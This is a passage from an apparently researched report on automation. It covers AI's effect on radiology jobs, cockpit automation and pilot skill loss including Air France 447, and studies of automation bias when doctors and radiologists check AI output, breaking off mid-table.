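Gans still thinks radiology is informative. People often call radiologists the canary in the coal mine, and he points out that a canary may die of something other than gas, but a living one means the air is safe. Radiology was clearly at risk because its images were digital and its tasks well defined, so its survival should make everyone else less worried. But that inference holds only if other workers are in a similar position, and most of them lack the rules that protect radiologists.

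I think the workload figures support a better reply on Gans's behalf. The law requires a radiologist's signature, but it doesn't limit how many reports one radiologist may sign in a day. If AI could do most of the reading, a few radiologists could legally check and sign what a whole department used to produce, and hospitals would need fewer of them. That hasn't happened, so legal protection can't be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, because a radiologist who is liable for every missed tumour has good reason to reread the whole scan, however good the AI's draft looks.

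### Where AI already replaces readings

The best evidence that AI can reduce the need for radiologists comes from breast screening. European programmes generally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 either to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two of them read it.

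*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the same trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due, or within two years of the last one.

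| MASAI result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

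Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial showed only that the AI group's rate was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Even so, in this large randomised trial, AI did a radiologist's work and patients did at least as well. A British trial that used AI in place of the second reader had a similar outcome, with 46% less human reading, according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026). In Denmark's Capital Region, where AI is already part of routine screening, the reading workload fell by 33.5%, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

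In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. AI reduced radiologists' workload by cutting second readings. Most American clinics don't have a second reader, so an American hospital could reduce its workload as much only by letting some scans go unread by any radiologist.

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara won the first European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the main study behind it, of 463,094 German women, tested radiologists who read with AI support and chose when to use it, rather than software working alone. Adoption by screening programmes will depend on national guidelines, and Vara doesn't expect it to happen immediately. If the system detects a problem at a site, such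 as a change in the cancer detection rate, it returns the site to full radiologist reading, which works only if the site still has enough radiologists to read every mammogram.

Some American hospital leaders would like to do the same. Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the country's largest public hospital system, said at a forum in March 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now if regulators allowed it (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*). AI would read the scans first, and radiologists would check only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, said that when its AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the hospital counted mistakes. In MASAI's AI group, about 16 women in 10,000 had an interval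 cancer, though some of those cancers had probably not been visible at screening.

Radiologists reacted angrily. One told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately kill patients. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* describes a financial objection from Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department. Radiologists' pay is less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, so dismissing all of them would save under $92 million a year. The department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will rescue hospital finances, though a manager might still want the savings.

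The Chinese health-check company iKang seems to have gone further than any of these. According to a University of Hong Kong case study (HKU, 2026), AI now reads the company's scans first and senior radiologists review the results. The radiologists who remained were mostly the more experienced ones. iKang raised their basic pay and added bonuses for extra readings, yet its total labour costs fell. AI there appears to have complemented the senior radiologists and substituted for the others, though this is only one company and the conditions of Chinese check-up clinics may not hold elsewhere.

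AI can replace a lot of human work in this way before national employment falls. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* puts Britain's shortage of radiologists at 30%. If hospitals have only 70 radiologists for every 100 they need, AI could take over 30% of the work before any radiologist was surplus.

### Complementarity, delay or protection

There are three possible explanations for why radiology is still thriving ten years after Hinton's speech. AI may complement radiologists. Hospitals may not have adopted enough good AI for it to matter yet. Or AI may already be able to do much of the work, with rules keeping radiologists in their jobs. We can't tell from national totals which explanations are right, but other data could help distinguish them.

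| What to measure | AI complements radiologists | Adoption is delayed | Rules protect demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and pay per hour at sites that adopt AI, compared with similar sites that don't | Both rise | Little difference | Little difference if radiologists must re-read everything |
| Accuracy of AI with a radiologist, compared with AI alone | Clearly better | Clearly better | About the same |
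| Pay and vacancies after a rule change allows AI-only reading | Hold up or rise | Hold up until AI improves | Fall soon |

Delayed adoption best fits the evidence for most American radiology. The tools are narrow, about half of radiologists don't use them, and output per radiologist has barely changed. AI may have made some radiologists' work more valuable, but nobody has shown that it explains the shortage. Ageing, attrition and limited training places would probably have caused a shortage without AI. Protection matters more in breast screening, where the software is strongest, but how much more is unclear because the MASAI trial did not test AI alone.

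The first screening programme to adopt autonomous reading will provide some of the missing evidence, especially if it introduces the system at some sites before others. Researchers could then compare missed cancers, vacancies and pay between the two groups. New York would offer a similar test if it changed its rules as Katz wants.

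## What did cockpit automation do to the number and the skill of pilots?

Airline pilots have worked with automation for more than fifty years, while radiologists have worked with modern AI for about ten. Over those decades, airlines cut the largest cockpit crews from five people to two, yet the world now has many more airline pilots. Regulators worry that these pilots are losing the ability to fly by hand. People therefore often cite aviation as proof that automation first raises the demand for human overseers and then erodes their skill.

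### Fewer people per flight, many more flights

In the early 1950s, a large airliner crossing an ocean might carry two pilots, a flight engineer who looked after the engines and fuel, a navigator and a radio operator. Radio operators left first, once crews could talk to the ground by voice instead of Morse code. Navigators followed in the 1960s and 1970s, when electronic systems could work out the aircraft's position. Flight engineers lasted longest. Some smaller jets of the 1960s, such as the Boeing 737, never needed one, but larger jets carried one until computers could monitor the engines and report faults. In 1981, a US presidential task force concluded, against the wishes of the main pilots' union, that two pilots could safely fly the next generation of jets. By the end of the decade, even the Boeing 747 came in a two-pilot version.

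Total employment depends on the crew per flight and the number of flights, and these moved in opposite directions. Airlines made roughly 9 million flights in 1970 and 38 million in 2019. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that every flight in 1970 had two pilots and an engineer, and every flight in 2019 had just two pilots. The crew per flight fell by a third, but the number of cockpit places to fill rose from 27 million to 76 million a year. Pilots' places rose more than fourfold, while engineers' places fell from 9 million to none. (In reality, many flights in 1970 already had no engineer, and very long flights now carry relief pilots.)

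US licence figures are consistent with this. The number of Americans with an airline transport pilot's licence rose from about 70,000 in 1980 to about 140,000 in 2000, while most flight engineers' jobs disappeared. Not everyone with the licence flies for an airline, so these figures are only a rough guide to employment.

This does not show that automation raised the demand for pilots. Saving an engineer's salary made each flight a little cheaper, but rising incomes, better engines and deregulation probably did much more to increase air travel. Airline rules also protect pilots' jobs by requiring at least two pilots on each flight, and a pilot can only be in one aircraft at a time, whereas the law lets one radiologist sign any number of reports. Pilot employment therefore follows air travel however good the autopilot gets. Automation did replace nearly all navigators and flight engineers.

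### Recent practice and total experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator. Each pilot flew a landing approach and then had to break it off, with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot or flight director (a display that shows which way to steer). Examiners rated 78% as good and 22% as tolerable but notably weaker.

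Total flying hours did not predict how well the pilots performed, but those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44). That matters because poor speed control has contributed to many accidents.

Ebbatson concludes that recent manual flying matters more than manual experience over a whole career, but his tables support this less well than they seem to. He compared dozens of measures of flying with each kind of experience, and found 12 statistically significant links with recent practice and 6 with long-term experience. But he appears to have used a more lenient test for recent practice. For the same number of pilots, a correlation of 0.38 has a p-value of 0.005 in the table for recent practice and 0.010 in the table for long-term experience. By the stricter test, about 5 of the 12 links with recent practice would remain significant,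 including the one with speed control.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had a larger sample and a better comparison. A European airline chose 126 of its pilots at random, which avoided the bias that arises when confident pilots volunteer. Each flew an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator, in gusty wind and low cloud. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

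| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flying hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The best predictor of a pilot's precision was whether they flew short-haul or long-haul. The long-haul pilots did worse, even though the long-haul captains had the most total experience. Age is unlikely to be the main reason, because the long-haul first officers were younger than the short-haul captains.

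An earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), reports that 7 of 27 long-haul captains strayed outside the limits of the licensing test, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. Some of the pilots seem to be the same in both studies.

Part of this difference may come from the aircraft. The long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. A bigger problem is that the subtitle of *Flying the Needles* attributes the loss of skill to automation, but both aircraft are highly automated. The long-haul pilots landed less often mainly because their flights were longer. The study is therefore good evidence that pilots lose precision without practice, but weaker evidence that automation deprives them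 of practice. An older simulator experiment, which Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues describe, tested the effect of automation more directly. In 1995, Veillette found that pilots who were used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal flight path than pilots who were not.

Pilots seem to know about the problem but may underestimate it. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought that flying an automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills. In a 2008 study by Gillen, pilots rated their skills higher than their simulator performance justified.

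### Steering and thinking

Besides steering, pilots without a flight computer have to keep track of where they are and what comes next, and notice when an instrument is wrong. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both steering and these mental skills in 16 volunteers. All flew the two-pilot 747 for US airlines, and they averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

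The 16 pilots still steered fairly well. While descending towards the airport without autopilot or flight director, they strayed off course once in 48 opportunities and missed an assigned altitude 5 times in 48. They had much more trouble navigating by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

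Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have alerted the pilots. When the altimeter in front of them began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 checked another altimeter. The other five ended up at the wrong altitude. When the experimenters blocked the airspeed sensors, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. (In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.) Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

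Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills by following closely what the automation does. If so, overseers could stay in practice by monitoring attentively, but perhaps conscientious pilots are simply better at both paying attention and navigating. The comparison between steering and navigating also isn't quite fair, because eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to stay sharp, but none of them practised navigating by beacons.

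An older experiment supports the distinction, however. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and steer well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations. These pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots continue to watch the automation.

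None of the airline studies followed the same pilots from before they used automation to years afterwards. They can show that pilots with less practice perform worse, but lack of practice may not be the cause, since pilots who are bad at flying by hand may avoid it. Simulators let researchers give dozens of pilots the same engine failure, which would be reckless in a real aircraft. But pilots in a simulator expect trouble, so these studies probably overestimate how well they would cope with a surprise. A less precise approach is also not necessarily a dangerous one, as no pilot in Ebbatson's study had failed the licence check that preceded it.

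### Air France 447

Writers on deskilling often mention Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes what happened next.

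At 2:10:05 the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The fault lasted little more than a minute, but the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and within a minute was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

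The co-pilots handled the aircraft poorly, but this looks more like never-skilling than deskilling. They had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in using the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude, where they expected the stall. Automation contributed, because pilots don't normally fly by hand at cruising altitude, and the BEA found that training did not make up for this.

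The co-pilots were also badly confused. They noticed they had lost their speed readings but didn't begin the procedure for that. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. One co-pilot was reading out fault messages and trying to call the captain back. The other may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, since he reduced thrust and said, "I have the impression we have speed." Better training might have prevented some of this confusion. Their courses had taught them to associate the aircraft's shaking with flying too fast as well as with a stall, but an A330 shakes like that only when it is close to a stall.

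The design of the cockpit made the confusion worse. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the cause. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes prompted the pilot to raise the nose. If he followed it, he showed automation bias, which pilots have also shown in simulators. The stall warning system discarded its data whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning could stop because the aircraft had slowed further and start again as it regained speed.

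Crews on other flights had also lost their speed readings in cruise. The BEA found that they hadn't carried out the emergency manoeuvre for it either, and many had doubted the stall warning, but they survived. Flight 447 seems to have differed in its long climb, so basic handling did matter. But a pilot who had flown by hand every week at low altitude might still have made the same mistake. Better sensors might have prevented the emergency. Air France was replacing that model of speed sensor and had modified its first aircraft two days before the accident.

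The BEA also criticised the assumption behind the fallback. Designers and regulators had expected pilots to steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. The co-pilots never steadied the aircraft, so they had little chance of doing the rest.

### What regulators did

*Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded to data showing an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand on normal flights when the workload was low, and to emphasise manual flying in training.

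A 2016 audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, concluded that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. According to the audit, the agency did have an overall estimate that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. But that average doesn't show which pilots rarely fly by hand.

PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp* adds that only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, which pilots spend most of a flight doing. The auditors interviewed managers at only nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016), so they may have missed good programmes elsewhere. That doesn't affect the finding that the regulator lacked the data.

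Airline policies on hand flying still vary widely in Europe. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reports that some airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends hand-flying practice on normal flights where feasible, but it is more cautious than the FAA, whose 2022 guidance suggests that pilots could fly by hand extensively in normal service. Hand flying on a real flight carries some risk, and EASA wants airlines to use flight data to check whether the benefits justify it. EASA's recommendations, like the FAA's, are not mandatory.

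### Flying became much safer anyway

Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight fell roughly 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Engines, weather radar, collision warnings and training also improved over those decades, so automation doesn't account for all of the gain. But EASA thinks it contributed substantially, by making routine flying more precise and reducing the opportunities for mistakes. Any loss of pilots' manual skill has caused far fewer deaths than all these changes together have prevented.

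The accident rate is a poor measure of pilots' skill, though, because very few flights depend on that skill. If better machines cause fewer emergencies, crashes can become rarer even while pilots get worse at handling the emergencies that remain. Similarly, a better AI system can let fewer errors through even if human oversight weakens. To detect a decline in pilots' skill, regulators would need to know how often pilots cope when the automation fails, as well as how often aircraft crash.

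### Proposals to fly with one pilot

The next possible cut in crew size would reduce the number of pilots. Very long flights now carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. Airbus and others have explored "extended minimum-crew operations", in which an airliner would carry only two pilots, and one would fly alone in cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

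Researchers studying the first idea for EASA reported in 2025 that they could not show it would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls in today's cockpits. They were concerned that a pilot left alone could fall ill or asleep, that a pilot who had just woken up could be groggy, and that there would be no colleague to catch mistakes. Flights with only one pilot aboard would have the same problems, without a second pilot to wake. EASA said it would first look at how newer cockpit technology could help two-pilot crews.

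Flight 447 shows the problem with relying on a resting pilot as the fallback, because the aircraft was already stalling when the captain reached the cockpit. But two pilots were at the controls throughout, and having the second one there did not prevent the crash.

If regulators eventually allow smaller crews, automation will begin to substitute for pilots directly. An airline that needs two pilots on a long flight instead of three would have to fly 50% more such flights to employ as many pilots. Air travel has grown by much more than that in the past, but that growth took decades.

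### How far AI oversight is like flying

Aviation had time to adapt, since cockpit crews shrank from five to two over about forty years. Some of the pilots Ebbatson tested had spent much of their careers on older, less automated airliners, and their skill may have partly hidden the effect of the new cockpits, as Bainbridge had feared would happen in industrial plants. A pilot can also fly the same type of aircraft for years, whereas a programmer may get a new AI model every few months and have to learn its weaknesses again.

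Pilots also get quick feedback, since the instruments show within seconds if they drift off course. Someone who approves a flawed contract or computer program may not discover the flaw for months, if ever. An autopilot that disconnects sounds a warning, but a wrong answer from an AI system often looks much like a right one. In that respect, overseeing AI is more like Casner's test with the secretly broken instruments than like an ordinary autopilot failure. Overseeing AI also depends mostly on diagnosis and hardly at all on steering, and Casner's pilots found diagnosis harder.

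Pilots can rehearse emergencies in simulators because engineers understand how aircraft behave, although the BEA found that simulators could not reproduce every way speed readings fail. Most office work has no comparable simulator. Pilots also need a licence and must keep passing tests. At the airline in the 2014 study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, they had four simulator sessions a year. An employee who approves an AI agent's actions usually needs no licence and may never have to show that they can do the work unaided.

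Many overseers of AI have more time than pilots, who can't stop the aircraft to think. Someone reviewing a contract, for example, can usually put it aside until a colleague has read it.

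## How often do people miss a machine's mistakes when checking its work?

A checker can have the skill a job requires and still miss a machine's mistake. Suppose a law firm uses a program that reads contracts and lists the risky clauses. If the program leaves out a risky clause and the lawyer doesn't spot it either, she has made an error of omission. If it wrongly lists a clause and she deletes that clause from the contract, even though the next page shows it is harmless, she has made an error of commission. These errors count as automation bias only if the program caused them. The lawyer might have misread the same clauses on her own, so a good experiment also measures how people do without the machine.

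### Why a reliable machine is harder to check

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 outputs a day from a system that is right 99% of the time. She will get about one error in a five-day week, and none in more than a third of weeks. If each check takes five minutes and she catches 80% of the errors, she does more than ten hours of checking for each error she catches. If the system improves to 99.9%, that rises to more than a hundred hours.

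Most of her rejections will also be mistaken. Suppose she wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs from the 99% system, she will correctly reject 8 and wrongly reject about 50, so about one in seven of her rejections will be right. With the 99.9% system, about one in sixty will be right.

People will probably miss a larger share of errors as the machine gets better. Attention drifts when almost nothing happens, as Bainbridge pointed out, and people search less hard for what they don't expect to find. It is also reasonable for a reviewer to defer to the machine once she has learned that her objections are usually wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test of medical advice from language models, notes that very accurate answers can make doctors more likely to accept the remaining errors.

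### Students with an unreliable assistant

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied both kinds of error in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified aircraft on a computer. They kept a symbol on target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were, so they could have caught every mistake by checking the gauges and map.

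On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses, against 83.7 for those without it. The published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), stresses that people without the aid did better, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the session as a whole.

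The aid raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. At those rates, it would do more good than harm as long as it was wrong on fewer than about one event in five. This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which they clearly aren't in a real aircraft.

The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they didn't trust it blindly. Those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, as one would expect if reliability makes people less careful. But this is only a correlation, because every aided student had an equally reliable aid.

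In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried some obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member, ordering people to verify every instruction and displaying the word "Verify" with each one made no significant difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did nothing for omissions. Perhaps that is because a wrong instruction at least gives people something to check, whereas silence does not. (The second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, so this was not a pure test of an extra pair of eyes.)

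Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional pilots in simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Skitka reports that the bias persisted even in crews of two pilots, which suggests it isn't limited to students, who have little to lose in a laboratory.

### Mammograms

Readers also made errors of omission when they used early programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. A British trial of one such program found no effect on readers' average performance, but it included few cancers that the program had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together 60 cases, including 30 cancers, of which the program had correctly marked only 10. Twenty readers who worked in breast screening saw the cases with the program's marks. They did so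 badly that the researchers gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers.

| What the program did | Cancers recalled by readers who saw the marks | Cancers recalled by readers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong place (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

Overall, readers who saw the marks recalled 52% of the cancers for further tests, compared with 68% for readers who did not. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but there was still a gap without them, at 61% compared with 73%.

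The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers who saw the program's marks may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, since they also recalled fewer healthy women and fewer of the correctly marked cancers. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap was widest, at 25 percentage points, where the program had marked nothing.

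These readers had good reason to find a case without marks reassuring, because the program put about two marks on the average case, most of them false alarms. In each set of 60 cases from the earlier trial, the unmarked ones included one or two cancers and 6 to 11 healthy women. In the new set, they included 9 cancers and 18 healthy women. The chance that an unmarked case was cancer had risen from roughly one in seven to one in three, and the researchers had deliberately not told the readers. Of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire, five thought the marks had been more useful than before. The risk could also change without readers knowing in a hospital that updates its software or starts to see different patients.

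Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or may have seen the abnormality and decided it was harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study that gives some support to the first explanation. When AI wrongly indicated no cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. But this could also fit the second explanation, because people presumably look away sooner from something they have decided is harmless.

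### Does experience protect people?

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested errors of commission in 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

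| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The harm is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column.

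Wrong advice may mislead people about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and others in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

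Researchers also plant errors far more often than a good system makes them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses of lung tissue with AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120, or a tenth, the pathologists made the diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's mistake, under the trial's strict definition. The pathologists did much better than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. But they would probably have got some of the 120 wrong without the AI, and its mistakes could not make those diagnoses worse.

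### Doctors and language models

A language model gives its reasons in fluent prose, which may make its mistakes more persuasive than a wrong mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had just completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

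Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received the original recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

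The training evidently did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice but not whether it is worse than none.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study that compared doctors with and without access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning about written cases compared with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did well by itself.

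*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, nearly all of them fully qualified, on 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. So these physicians read the evidence and were misled by it, rather than simply skipping the check. The numbers are small, and it may be easier to find a plausible source for a wrong answer when the question is hard.

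Answering first may have helped them resist, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the order matters even for physicians. Experience with a system may not protect people much either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, finds that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

In everyday practice, it is even harder to tell whether people trust a machine too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists at one American health system. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year after it arrived, and 12% in the second. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it, and either would lower the rejection rate. Patients'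 death rates hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Ignoring good advice

If the AI in that hospital was usually right, the radiologists who rejected its findings in the first year were making the opposite mistake, dismissing correct advice. Chanda's physicians made it too, and they lost more correct answers this way than by following bad advice. In 171 cases, the physician was wrong and the model was right, and in 61 of them the physician did not adopt the model's answer. Physicians gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one only 17 times.

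In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, while seeing the patient's history did. The predictions improved accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain.

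Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, which alone would only have wasted some of the benefit. But they also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist initially puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. A faint shadow on the X-ray raises her estimate to 60%, and the AI also reports 60% because of the same shadow. If she counts the AI's report as separate evidence, her estimate will rise to about 69%, although she has learned almost nothing new. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

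Experts may be more likely than non-experts to ignore correct advice from an AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a mistake after seeing a correct suggestion, and more likely to abandon a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it.

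In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict which of 140 radiologists AI would help. So a hospital can't assume that its most senior radiologists will use AI's advice best, even if they are better at resisting bad suggestions.

### When a person and an AI do better together

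Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

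The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns, with the same design and an AI of equal accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
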